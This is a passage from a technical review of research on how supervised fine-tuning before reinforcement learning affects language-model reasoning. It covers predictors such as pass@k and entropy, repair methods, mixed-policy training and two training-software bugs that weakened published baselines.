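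The released models being compared differ in far more than their number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers, so their figures can't show whether a model still tries different strategies before it answers, which matters more for RL. The training data also overlapped with four of the six test sets that could be checked. A model that has memorized a solution will repeat it, which looks like narrowing among correct answers. However, the researchers found similar patterns on the tests without much overlap.

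### Models whose pass@k did not fall

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the drop in pass@k that Dang's group had reported and found no consistent sign of it. They compared four finished models with the models they had started from. Each cell gives the change in pass@1 and then in pass@10, in percentage points:

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
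|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B, SFT | +5.7, +13.5 | +11.9, +10.4 | +5.8, +9.7 |
| DeepScaleR, RL | +9.0, +0.2 | +4.4, +2.2 | +6.1, −1.7 |
| II-Thought, RL | +2.5, −3.6 | +0.8, +1.2 | +6.3, +0.2 |
| Open-RS3, RL | +1.5, +1.5 | −1.0, +1.4 | −0.9, +0.4 |

Three of the four models got their extra training from RL, so they show little about SFT. The exception, S1.1-7B, improved on every measure. Dang and colleagues followed pass@k through a whole SFT run and saw it peak and then decline. The two results are compatible because pass@10 can end higher than it started even after falling from a peak, which a comparison of only the first and last models can't detect.

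In Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures, both drops in pass@10 came with gains in pass@1, which contradicts their statement that pass@k fell only when pass@1 did. DeepScaleR's pass@10 also improved less than its pass@1 on all three tests, as one would expect if RL mostly makes occasional successes reliable. But a single problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME, which has 30 problems, and 2.5 points on the AMC set, which has 40. The tests have too few problems for such small drops to establish a collapse, or for the results to rule one out.

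*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by running RL on checkpoints from partway through pretraining. RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This suggests that SFT changes how RL affects the variety of a model's answers. The models with SFT didn't necessarily end up worse, because SFT may have raised their pass@32 before RL lowered it.

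### What changes in the weights

All these measurements use a model's answers. *When RL Fails after SFT* also examines the weights. Its researchers fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 100,000 mathematics examples, saved it after 2 and 32 epochs, and ran the same GRPO training from both checkpoints:

| Measurement | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT loss on the training examples | 0.111 | 0.002 |
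| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Pass@1 on MATH-500 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Pass@k minus pass@1 on MATH-500 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Average score on eight tests, before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score on eight tests, after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |

Thirty more epochs of fine-tuning added 0.6 points to pass@1 on MATH-500 and removed most of the model's entropy. RL then raised the average score by 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 points when it started from the two-epoch checkpoint.

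The better of these two starting points had both higher pass@k, 30.5 against 27.0, and higher entropy, so either measure would have identified it. But a third, less trained checkpoint had the highest entropy of the three, 0.281, and the lowest pass@k, 23.4. High entropy can simply mean that a model hasn't learned the task yet.

The two checkpoints differed most in entropy at numerical answers, formula formatting and the words that connect steps of reasoning. Lower entropy at the connecting words may matter most for RL, because a solution can change direction there.

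After two epochs of SFT, the weights had moved moderately and fairly evenly from their original values. After 32 epochs, they had moved much further, and a small share had moved extremely far. RL changed the weights far less than SFT had.

During RL, the over-trained model had larger gradients but smaller weight changes. This is possible because the experiment used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Doubling every gradient therefore leaves the steps about the same size. Steps shrink when a weight's gradient keeps changing direction, because successive updates then partly cancel. The pattern suggests that this happened in the over-trained model, though this is an inference from how AdamW works, not a finding of the experiment.

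The researchers describe the over-trained model as having lost "plasticity", a term from earlier work on neural networks that become harder to train the longer they have been learning. They define plasticity as an SFT model's ability to improve in response to reward during later RL. Under this definition, a loss of plasticity is the same thing as a smaller gain from RL, so it can't explain why the gain is smaller. An explanation has to identify a property the model has before RL begins, such as low entropy or displaced weights.

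The experiment gives good evidence that longer SFT caused the worse result in this model, because both checkpoints were trained on the same examples in the same order and then went through the same RL. It gives much weaker evidence about how longer SFT did this, because entropy, memorization and the distance the weights had moved all changed together. The researchers also switched off weight decay and kept the learning rate constant so that over-training would have its full effect. Ordinary SFT usually uses weight decay, a falling learning rate and far fewer than 32 epochs, so few developers will end up with a checkpoint this extreme.

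The RL settings may also have contributed. The mathematics runs included a small penalty for drifting from the SFT checkpoint. Such a penalty is more restrictive when the checkpoint is extremely certain, because giving noticeable probability to a token it had almost ruled out counts as a large departure. A second experiment trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks for a shop without this penalty, and the over-trained model again finished lower on those tasks, at 70.3 against 78.3. The penalty therefore can't be the whole explanation. On airline tasks, however, the over-trained model finished higher, at 19.9 against 16.1.

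A better test of causation would change one of these properties while holding the others fixed. The same paper's repair, which moves the weights partway back toward the base model, comes closer to such a test.

### Forecasting the score after RL

Kang and colleagues tested forecasts on many more checkpoints. They compared three predictors of a model's pass@1 after RL: its pass@1 before RL, its pass@64 before RL, and its loss on held-out SFT examples. They judged the forecasts in two ways.

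One was the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores. If there are n models without ties and d is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank, then

Rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If a forecast ranks five models correctly except for swapping the top two, its rank correlation with the actual order is still high, at 0.9, but a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong model.

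The other, R², measures how close the predicted scores are to the actual ones:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average for every model scores 0. To calculate R², Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to some of the models, used it to predict the others, and averaged the results over 100 random divisions. Each cell below gives the rank correlation and then R²:

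| What varied in SFT | Model | Checkpoints | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition | Llama3-8B | 16 | 0.75, 0.57 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.95, 0.87 |
| Amount and repetition | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 10 | 0.78, 0.29 | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 17 | 0.69, 0.58 | not usable | 0.94, 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 12 | 0.70, 0.73 | not usable | 0.98, 0.98 |

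Pass@64 and held-out loss both did better than pass@1 wherever they could be used. Pass@64 was especially good for comparing example sets. For Mistral models that differed in the amount of SFT, it ranked the checkpoints well but predicted their scores much less accurately, and held-out loss was better for predicting scores.

These are the best forecasts available, but each is based on 10 to 17 checkpoints. The 100 random divisions reuse the same few checkpoints, so they can't show how well a forecast would work on a new batch. The results also varied a lot between divisions. For Mistral, the R² of 0.79 for held-out loss had a reported spread of 0.26.

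The rank correlations for Llama's example sets come from even smaller comparisons. Kang and colleagues divided the 17 checkpoints into three groups by SFT budget and averaged the correlations within the groups. In a group of six, swapping two adjacent checkpoints in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.94.

In the rows on the amount of SFT, the Llama figures come from lines fitted to 5 of the 16 checkpoints, although the paper describes fitting half of them. Fitting half raises R² for pass@1 to 0.64 and gives 0.88 for each of the other two predictors, so they still outperform pass@1, but by somewhat less than the main result suggests.

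A bigger concern is that Kang and colleagues left Qwen3-4B out of the forecasting tests, because it didn't appear to benefit from the SFT datasets and its scores after RL were close together. Yet this was the model whose final score fell with more epochs of SFT, and many example sets were worse for it than no SFT at all. Nobody knows whether pass@64 or held-out loss would have predicted this harm. The forecasts are also for each checkpoint's best RL run, not a typical one.

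### Why held-out loss works only within one example set

When SFT repeated the same examples, loss on the held-out examples eventually rose sharply even as pass@1 kept improving. This is probably because pass@1 depends only on whether the model's own answers are correct, whereas the loss depends on how much probability the model gives to someone else's solution. A model that puts nearly all its probability on its own wording will give very low probabilities to many tokens in other solutions, even correct ones, and each of those tokens adds heavily to the loss.

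The same property prevents comparisons between example sets. Suppose one model learns from short solutions full of stock phrases and another from long solutions with many changes of direction. If we test each model on unseen examples from its own set, the first will probably have the lower loss because its text is easier to predict, even if it reasons worse. If we test both on long solutions, the second has an advantage because it trained on similar text. Kang and colleagues note that a fair comparison would need a common validation set that represents all the candidates, which they didn't have.

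Even within one example set, held-out loss detects overfitting only when it affects examples similar to those in the set. In Jin and colleagues' card game, held-out loss kept falling while the model's performance under changed rules got worse.

### Where pass@k fails

Aphale and Liu's experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder are the clearest counterexample. Before RL, pass@64 stayed between 0.897 and 0.932 across the five SFT lengths they tested, a difference of less than two tasks out of 40. It did not predict the large differences in pass@10 that appeared during RL.

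Pass@10 before RL was a worse predictor. In the larger evaluation, the rank correlation between average pass@10 before and after RL was −0.7 across the five lengths of SFT, so models that scored higher before RL tended to score lower after it. For DeepSeek-Coder, the same correlation was +1. A developer could not have told from pass@10 alone which case applied.

Part of the problem is that a large k hides differences that matter to RL. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@64 of 0.96, and one that solves it half the time has a pass@64 of nearly 1. But only 34% of the first model's groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 99% of the second's. Pass@64 is therefore most informative on tests with many problems that the model almost never solves. Kang and colleagues' benchmarks included decades of AIME problems and a set of olympiad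 questions, which may be why pass@64 worked better for them. Another possible reason is that they were predicting pass@1, whereas Aphale and Liu mostly followed pass@10.

Pass@k may also fail to predict performance after RL when the SFT method changes. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models, most of them trained with altered SFT losses. Ranking the models before RL by pass@1 or by pass@k at large k did not reliably match their ranking after RL. An altered loss can change how a model spreads its probability across outputs, so a relationship between pass@k and later RL performance found with the standard loss may not hold.

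In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterward, which gives some support for using pass@k to predict the results of RL. But those checkpoints came from different stages of pretraining and differed so much in ability that almost any sensible test would have ranked them roughly correctly. Choosing between two checkpoints from the same SFT run is much harder.

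### What to measure before starting RL

| Measurement | Work for each checkpoint | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | A few answers per problem | Useful for spotting undertrained models, but misleading after repeated epochs |
| Held-out loss | One pass over unseen examples, with no sampling | Good for comparing amounts of SFT on one dataset |
| Pass@64 | At least 64 answers per problem | The best evidence for comparing example sets, but weak on easy tests |
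| Entropy | One pass over prompts, or a small sample of answers | A warning sign with no cutoff that works across models |
| Change in weights | A comparison of two saved models | Too little evidence to use for choosing a checkpoint |
| Share of mixed groups on the RL problems | 8 to 16 answers per problem | Well grounded in how GRPO works, but largely untested as a forecast |

The share of mixed groups is a sensible first measurement. Sampling 16 answers to each of 500 RL problems takes 8,000 answers, about as many as four GRPO steps with 128 problems each. The same answers also give pass@1 and pass@2 on those problems. A very low share means the model will learn slowly at first. More SFT or easier problems may help if the problems are too hard, but not if they are too easy. A high share is less conclusive, since Aphale and Liu's worst checkpoint would have started with plenty of mixed groups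 if its success rate had been similar on every problem.

Pass@64 takes far more compute to measure. Kang and colleagues estimated it from 256 answers per problem, or 128,000 answers for a test of 500 problems. Three epochs of RL on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with 16 rollouts per problem in each epoch, require 360,000 answers. The measurement therefore needs about a third as much sampling as that RL run, and no weight updates. Sampling only 64 answers per problem takes less compute but gives a much noisier estimate, because each problem then counts as either solved or unsolved.

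To avoid measuring pass@64 on every checkpoint, Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding those with both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. This works for checkpoints trained on the same dataset. If the checkpoints were trained on different datasets, a developer has to measure pass@64 on all of them.

Predicting a score rather than a ranking also requires running RL on a few checkpoints to fit the line. For Llama, lines that used pass@64 and were fitted to three checkpoints predicted the scores of the other 13 with an average R² of 0.80. If each of the three checkpoints needs four RL runs of up to five days, the runs could take 60 days on one eight-GPU machine, which makes sense only for a developer with many candidates to compare.

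Entropy takes little compute to measure, but its values can't be compared reliably between projects. The two-epoch EvoLM checkpoint did well in RL even though its entropy of 0.184 was almost exactly at the 0.18 cutoff in Aphale and Liu's warning test. That test also misjudged some of their own runs, and the two projects measured entropy at different places in the text. A sharp fall in entropy from one checkpoint to the next in the same SFT run is a better reason for concern than any particular value.

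A benchmark score would not have exposed the mismatch between rollouts and updates that spoiled RL from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues' 16-epoch checkpoint, so developers of tool-using models should measure this mismatch too. They can compare the token probabilities that the rollout software and the update software calculate for the same few rollouts.

Small differences in any of these scores may be noise. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated tests with 20 random seeds, pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, and it varied most on the small competition sets. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. Checkpoints should also be tested with the same hardware, software and sampling settings, and a lead of one or two problems is best treated as a tie.

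If the measurements disagree, a short trial of RL can help. In Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs, the checkpoints with longer SFT were already behind at the first test, after 50 of 400 steps, so a trial would have taken an eighth of the steps of a full run. But Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best. A trial is therefore better for detecting a checkpoint that is about to collapse than for choosing between two that are both improving.

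## Trials of repairs

Trying a repair can also test what caused the problem. If researchers change SFT so that a model keeps more varied answers, and RL then produces a better model, lost variety was probably part of the problem. This evidence is weaker when a repair changes several things at once, as most do. Failed repairs are harder to interpret. Aphale and Liu found that a KL penalty and label smoothing both made matters worse, but they tried each at only one strength.

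### Losses that leave room for other answers

The standard SFT loss takes probability from every token except the one in the example, and continues until that token's probability reaches 1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a loss called GEM that weakens both tendencies.

Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. A step of standard SFT lowers the raw scores of the other three in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and raises the third by the total, 0.8. The simplest form of GEM lowers only the score of the most likely token, here the first, and stops once the third becomes the most likely. The version that the researchers tested falls between these two methods. It lowers the other tokens' scores in proportion to a sharpened copy of the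 model's probabilities, here 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06, so the least likely token's score falls less than in standard SFT.

They also prove that this training converges to a flatter version of the data's distribution. With their setting, if the examples continue a sentence one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, the model learns probabilities of about 82% and 18%.

After three epochs on general chat data, Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the standard loss. On the HumanEval programming problems, a single answer was correct about 33% of the time with either loss, but pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with the standard loss. So a model can keep much of the variety that standard SFT removes and still be about as accurate. The paper leaves to future work whether this variety matters for RL.

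The more obvious repair, adding an entropy bonus to the standard loss, worked badly. The model began inserting stray code and foreign word fragments into its sentences, because the bonus acts most strongly on tokens whose probability should be close to zero. Aphale and Liu explained their failure with label smoothing in much the same way.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limited the speed of SFT instead and did follow it with RL. They borrowed the clipping rule from PPO. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability in a recent copy of the model. Training then maximizes

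min(r, 1 + ε), with ε = 0.28

A token that had a probability of 0.10 in the copy stops contributing once it reaches 0.128. The copy is refreshed as training proceeds, so the token can rise again later, but no single stretch of training can move it far. The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical traces and then ran DAPO, the variant of GRPO that skips groups without signal. These are average scores before and after RL:

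| Model and tests | Standard SFT | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 48.0, then 52.4 | 47.0, then 53.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 36.8, then 40.5 | 35.9, then 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 57.9, then 59.9 | 61.3, then 64.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, other subjects | 50.5, then 53.2 | 59.3, then 62.0 |

In mathematics, proximal SFT started about a point behind and finished about a point ahead with both models. This would be expected if it had preserved exploration, and entropy did stay higher during RL, but the reversal is small.

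Much of the larger gain outside mathematics comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Llama scored 71.0% on it after proximal SFT and RL, compared with 31.9% after standard SFT and RL. Almost all of that gap existed before RL began. Proximal SFT had avoided damaging the skill, and RL on mathematics did little to restore it in the model given standard SFT.

Developers could also keep the standard loss and stop fine-tuning sooner. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that the checkpoint with the best score often wasn't the best start for RL. They attribute this to drift away from the base model's distribution, which begins before ordinary overfitting. Checkpoints taken when the model's outputs were most varied consistently gave better models after RL. The researchers measured variety by entropy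 and by self-BLEU, which scores how much wording a model's answers to one prompt share.

The same researchers built this idea into AESL, a loss that adjusts training for individual tokens and short stretches of text, and they report that it beats early stopping. Stopping at peak variety seems to need a safeguard against stopping too early, since the least trained EvoLM-4B checkpoint had the highest entropy.

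### Weighting examples by what the model would write

Zhang and colleagues addressed a different cause. A teacher's solution may include steps that the student model would almost never take by itself. SFT trains the student on those steps anyway, but during RL the student learns only from its own attempts, and much of that training may therefore be wasted. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token when the student is unlikely to continue from it as the teacher did.

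For each token j of an example, let Δⱼ be the student's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. In an example of T tokens, the weight on the loss at position t is

Gₜ = γ^(T − t) · Δₜ₊₁ · Δₜ₊₂ · … · Δ_T

where γ is a discount of 0.999. Suppose the example consists of the tokens A, B and C. The teacher gave B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.4, so the ratios are 1/3 and 1/2. Ignoring the discount, C has a weight of 1 because nothing follows it, B has a weight of 1/2, and A has a weight of 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.17. The student learns little from A because it would rarely go on to B and C.

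A product of thousands of ratios can become extremely large or close to zero, so PEAR limits each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. With that limit, the weights in the example differ little, at 0.85, 0.92 and 1. The effect builds up over a long solution, and a hundred such disagreements in a row would reduce a weight to about 0.0003.

Before testing PEAR, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better SFT loss leads to a better model after RL. They trained 19 models from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with different losses, ran the same GRPO on each, and tested them on logic puzzles from a collection called SynLogic. Some losses used only the tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability, and others only the unlikely ones. A selection of the pass@1 scores before and after RL, in percent:

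| SFT loss | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.5, then 30.0 | 10.0, then 42.5 |
| Standard, likely tokens only | 20.0, then 10.0 | 33.8, then 58.8 |
| 1 − p, likely tokens only | 13.8, then 18.8 | 37.5, then 42.5 |
| Standard, unlikely tokens only | 10.0, then 10.0 | 10.0, then 26.3 |
| Standard plus a weak KL penalty | 10.0, then 42.8 | not listed |
| PEAR | 20.0, then 45.0 | 32.5, then 63.8 |

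The loss that gave the 4-billion-parameter model its best SFT score, 37.5%, led to 42.5% after RL. Standard SFT led to the same score after RL, although the model scored only 10% before it. Across the eight versions of this model, SFT scores partly predicted scores after RL, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, but the version with the highest SFT score finished 21 points below the best version after RL.

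Some of these figures may be unreliable. The results for the smaller model include a second entry for PEAR, which falls from 32.5% to 22.5% during RL and ends below standard SFT. This entry's scores before RL are identical to those of the larger model, so it may be a copying error. For this entry and for standard SFT, the reported pass@128 is also lower than pass@8, which can't happen if both come from the same samples. This weakens the evidence from these models that pass@k at large k fails to predict results after RL. Most of the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of only 80 puzzles.

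The weakest KL penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried ended at 42.8% on the smaller model, close to PEAR and well above standard SFT, although they conclude that such penalties bring no improvement over standard SFT. Stronger penalties ended at 22.5% and 8.8%. A weak KL penalty is simpler than PEAR and might give a developer most of its benefit on these puzzles.

In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues included a useful control that weights each token by its own ratio instead of the ratios of the tokens that follow. These are average scores after GRPO, in percent:

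| Qwen3 base model | Standard SFT | Token's own ratio | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.7B | 23 | 18 | 26 |
| 4B | 39 | 38 | 44 |
| 8B | 36 | 30 | 41 |

PEAR's gains of three to five points disappear in the control, so the benefit comes from favoring text the student could plausibly continue, not just tokens it finds likely. A cruder version of PEAR, which multiplies all the ratios in a solution and gives every token the same weight, also did well. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it scored 57.5% on puzzles, compared with 45.0% for the usual version and 68.8% for a version that weights tokens in blocks of eight. The cruder version amounts to choosing solutions that suit the student, which fits Yu, He and colleagues' suggestion that traces close to a model's own writing do less damage.

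The largest gain in mathematics came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on its own reasoning traces. Its average after RL was 14% with standard SFT and 39% with PEAR. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the large difference between the model's style and the new teacher's. But they left RL without further SFT out of this comparison, and it may have been the best choice for a model that could already reason. They did include it in a test on other puzzles, where SFT clearly helped. Qwen3-4B solved 8.0% after RL alone, 49.5% after standard SFT and RL, and 59.8% after PEAR and RL.

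All the main SFT runs lasted one epoch, so the PEAR results are evidence about unsuitable examples, not repetition. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether PEAR would protect a model trained for eight or 32 epochs.

### Changing the weights afterward

A developer who already has an over-trained checkpoint can alter it directly. Dang and colleagues simply averaged two checkpoints from the same SFT run, the last one and the one from after the first epoch. For every weight in the model,

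new weight = ½ · early weight + ½ · late weight

The early checkpoint gave varied answers, and the late one had the higher pass@1. Averaging the two checkpoints gave a pass@1 at least as high as the late one's and recovered almost all the lost pass@k.

Dang and colleagues then ran GRPO on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B from the early, late and averaged checkpoints. The averaged models reached higher pass@1 with less training data than either of the others. This gives some support to the view that variety matters, but the averaged models also had higher pass@1 than the early checkpoints before RL, so variety may not explain the whole gain. The results are learning curves for two small models, and the researchers leave larger models to later work.

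They also give a reason to make the repair before RL. In a simplified model, they prove that RL, with or without a KL penalty, converges to a policy with no more variety among equally good choices than the starting policy had. This means that RL won't bring back variety that SFT removed, which agrees with Cheng, Huang and colleagues' theorem.

The repair in *When RL Fails after SFT*, called Rejuvenation, blends the over-trained model with the base model rather than with an early checkpoint, again in equal parts. A second step looks for the neurons (here single rows or columns of a weight matrix) most responsible for the model's excessive certainty. It finds the positions in sample answers where entropy has changed most from the base model, ranks neurons by how much they raise the score of the token at each position, and resets the top 1% for each position to their base-model values.

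The researchers applied this to the EvoLM-4B checkpoint with 32 epochs of SFT. These are the average scores after the same RL:

| Start for RL | Mathematics | Other subjects | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs with the DFT loss | 18.3 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| 32 epochs, then blending | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, then blending and reset | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |

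Blending alone closed the whole gap to the two-epoch checkpoint. DFT, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, closed little of it. Before RL, the fully repaired model averaged 5.4, compared with 10.0 for the over-trained one, so this is another case in which the checkpoint with the worse SFT score scored far higher after RL.

The case for resetting neurons is weaker, since it added at most half a point, and only at some settings. Resetting 1% or 2% per position gave 17.5 and 17.3, but resetting 0.5% gave 16.7 and resetting 4% gave 15.6, both below blending alone. With differences this small, repeated runs would be needed to tell a real benefit from chance. Resetting randomly chosen neurons would show whether the ranking matters.

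On customer-service tasks with Qwen3-8B, the full repair raised the retail score from 70.3 to 77.0 but lowered the airline score from 19.9 to 17.5. The paper says the repaired model beat the moderately trained one on both kinds of task, but in the reported results the repaired model scored lower on retail tasks, at 77.0 against 78.3.

The practical benefit over stopping SFT early is modest, since two epochs of SFT gave the same average after RL as 32 epochs followed by blending. But the full repair also raised the two-epoch checkpoint's average, from 17.0 to 17.6. Its mathematics score fell from 20.0 to 18.9 and the gain came entirely from other subjects, so the repair partly trades the skill that SFT taught for the base model's broader abilities.

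Blending halves the distance that SFT moved the weights, but it also makes the model less certain and undoes some memorization, so any of these effects could explain its success. PEAR is evidence that the direction in which the weights move matters as well as the distance. It moved the weights further from the base model than standard SFT did, yet it led to better results after RL, and the weights then moved less during RL.

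### Mixing the two steps

If SFT before RL is the problem, another solution is not to have a separate SFT step. "Mixed-policy" methods let a model learn from a teacher's solutions and from its own attempts during the same stage of training:

- LUFFY puts one of the teacher's solutions into each GRPO group along with seven of the model's own. Even if all seven fail, the group still contains a success.
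- SRFT adds the SFT loss and the RL loss together in every batch and uses the model's entropy to set the balance between them.
- ReLIFT alternates between the two and saves SFT for problems the model hasn't solved.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a teacher's solution and has it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem when every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise.

All five methods address the lack of signal on hard problems, and their developers reported better results than from SFT followed by RL. Those reports looked like good evidence that the usual two steps leave a model weaker than it could be.

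Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that the evidence for mixed-policy methods rested on faulty comparisons. Two bugs in widely used training software had weakened the SFT baselines. The mixed-policy methods ran on different software, which the more serious bug didn't affect.

### Two bugs

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on several GPUs. To save memory, developers often process a batch of examples in smaller pieces, called micro-batches, and add up the gradients before changing the weights. They may also move the optimizer's data from the GPU to ordinary memory (offloading). When they did both with certain DeepSpeed settings, only the gradient from the first micro-batch reached the optimizer. If a batch of 64 examples was divided into four micro-batches, 48 had no effect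 on the model. The bug dates from September 2024. Training appeared to run normally, and the bug went unnoticed in several programs that rely on DeepSpeed, including OpenRLHF, TRL and LlamaFactory.

The other bug was in how some programs averaged the loss across micro-batches. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The average over all tokens is 1.1. The faulty code averaged the two averages and got 1.5, which gives each token in the smaller micro-batch five times as much influence as it should have. OpenRLHF, LlamaFactory and early versions of verl all had this bug. Because answers vary in length, it affected almost every step of SFT.

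Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF, fixing the two bugs separately and together. The average score on six tests was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the averaging fixed, 53.4 with only the optimizer fixed and 54.0 with both fixed. The same training in a current version of verl, which had neither bug, gave 53.8. The agreement between the two programs is strong evidence that the bugs caused the lower scores.

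Another problem with SRFT's baseline was its SFT learning rate, which was ten times lower than the other projects used. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 when they repeated this SFT and 53.8 when they used the other projects' settings.

With the software corrected, they ran three epochs of SFT on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, followed by 500 steps of GRPO. These are the average scores:

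| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

On mathematics, SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 points with Llama. With Llama, even SFT without RL beat every mixed method by more than 12 points. With Qwen, SRFT remained ahead on other subjects.

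Limozin and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the models' prior knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math's original training included a great deal of mathematics, while Llama's included little. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of RL. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never exceeded 30%. Llama apparently learned too slowly from one teacher solution in a group of eight, whereas a separate SFT stage gave it enough skill for RL to improve. SFT brought the same benefit in the experiments with models that rarely succeeded at first.

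Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores in the comparison from the original papers. In their rerun on Qwen, LUFFY averaged 46.3, below the published 50.1 shown in the table. The published scores for Llama also come from a simpler prompt. These weaknesses could not plausibly explain a gap of 22 points, but they make the 3.8-point lead with Qwen less certain.

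They also say SFT followed by RL needs less compute, but this is true only of a shortened version. That version, with 50 steps of RL at a higher learning rate, averaged 55.6 in mathematics and used about 55% as much compute as LUFFY. Counted the same way, the 500-step version that scored 57.0 would need more than twice as much compute as LUFFY.

### What the corrected comparison leaves open

These results remove the evidence that mixed methods are better than SFT followed by RL. But a mixed stage might still help after a proper SFT step, as Limozin and colleagues say.

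The results are even less informative about over-training. Every corrected run used three epochs of SFT, so the experiment can't show what happens after ten or thirty. It also didn't test RL without SFT. A model can benefit from three epochs of SFT before RL and still be harmed by many more, as Mistral-NeMo was in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The results do count against the broader claim that a separate SFT step of ordinary length leaves RL too little room to improve the model.

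One result supports the view that RL can repair damage. The corrected SFT model scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing would give on its four-option questions. After RL on mathematics alone, it scored 40.6%. Without a score for the base model, it isn't clear how much of this gain was recovery and how much was new ability.

The bugs could have affected other research on SFT and RL. The optimizer bug, the more serious of the two, requires an affected version of DeepSpeed, an offloaded optimizer and more than one micro-batch per update. It can't have affected the GEM experiments, which used DeepSpeed without offloading the optimizer. Kang and colleagues ran their SFT in LlamaFactory, as did the researchers who trained EvoLM-4B for 32 epochs. The averaging bug is more likely than the optimizer bug to have affected these two studies, because it doesn't require such an unusual combination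 of settings.

Neither bug obviously explains why longer SFT led to worse results after RL. Within each project, the short and long runs used the same software, so a bug would have weakened both. With four micro-batches per update, however, the optimizer bug would mean that eight epochs trained the model on only about as many examples as two epochs normally do. If anything, the harm would then have started after less SFT than the researchers thought.

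The averaging bug matters more for experiments on length, because it gives extra weight to tokens in short examples when a training set mixes short and long ones. Kang and colleagues' best Qwen3 model was trained on such a mixture, half very short examples and half very long. Repeating that run with correct averaging would show whether the model's advantage came from the mixture or from the incorrect weighting.

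## What AI laboratories report from their own training

Most of the experiments on SFT before RL used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. AI laboratories train far larger models. Some explain in technical reports how much SFT they use and why, but they seldom include a comparison to support the explanation.

### DeepSeek's model without SFT

DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration, so they trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without any SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they ran GRPO on a base model with 671 billion parameters for 10,400 steps, with 512 rollouts per step. During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

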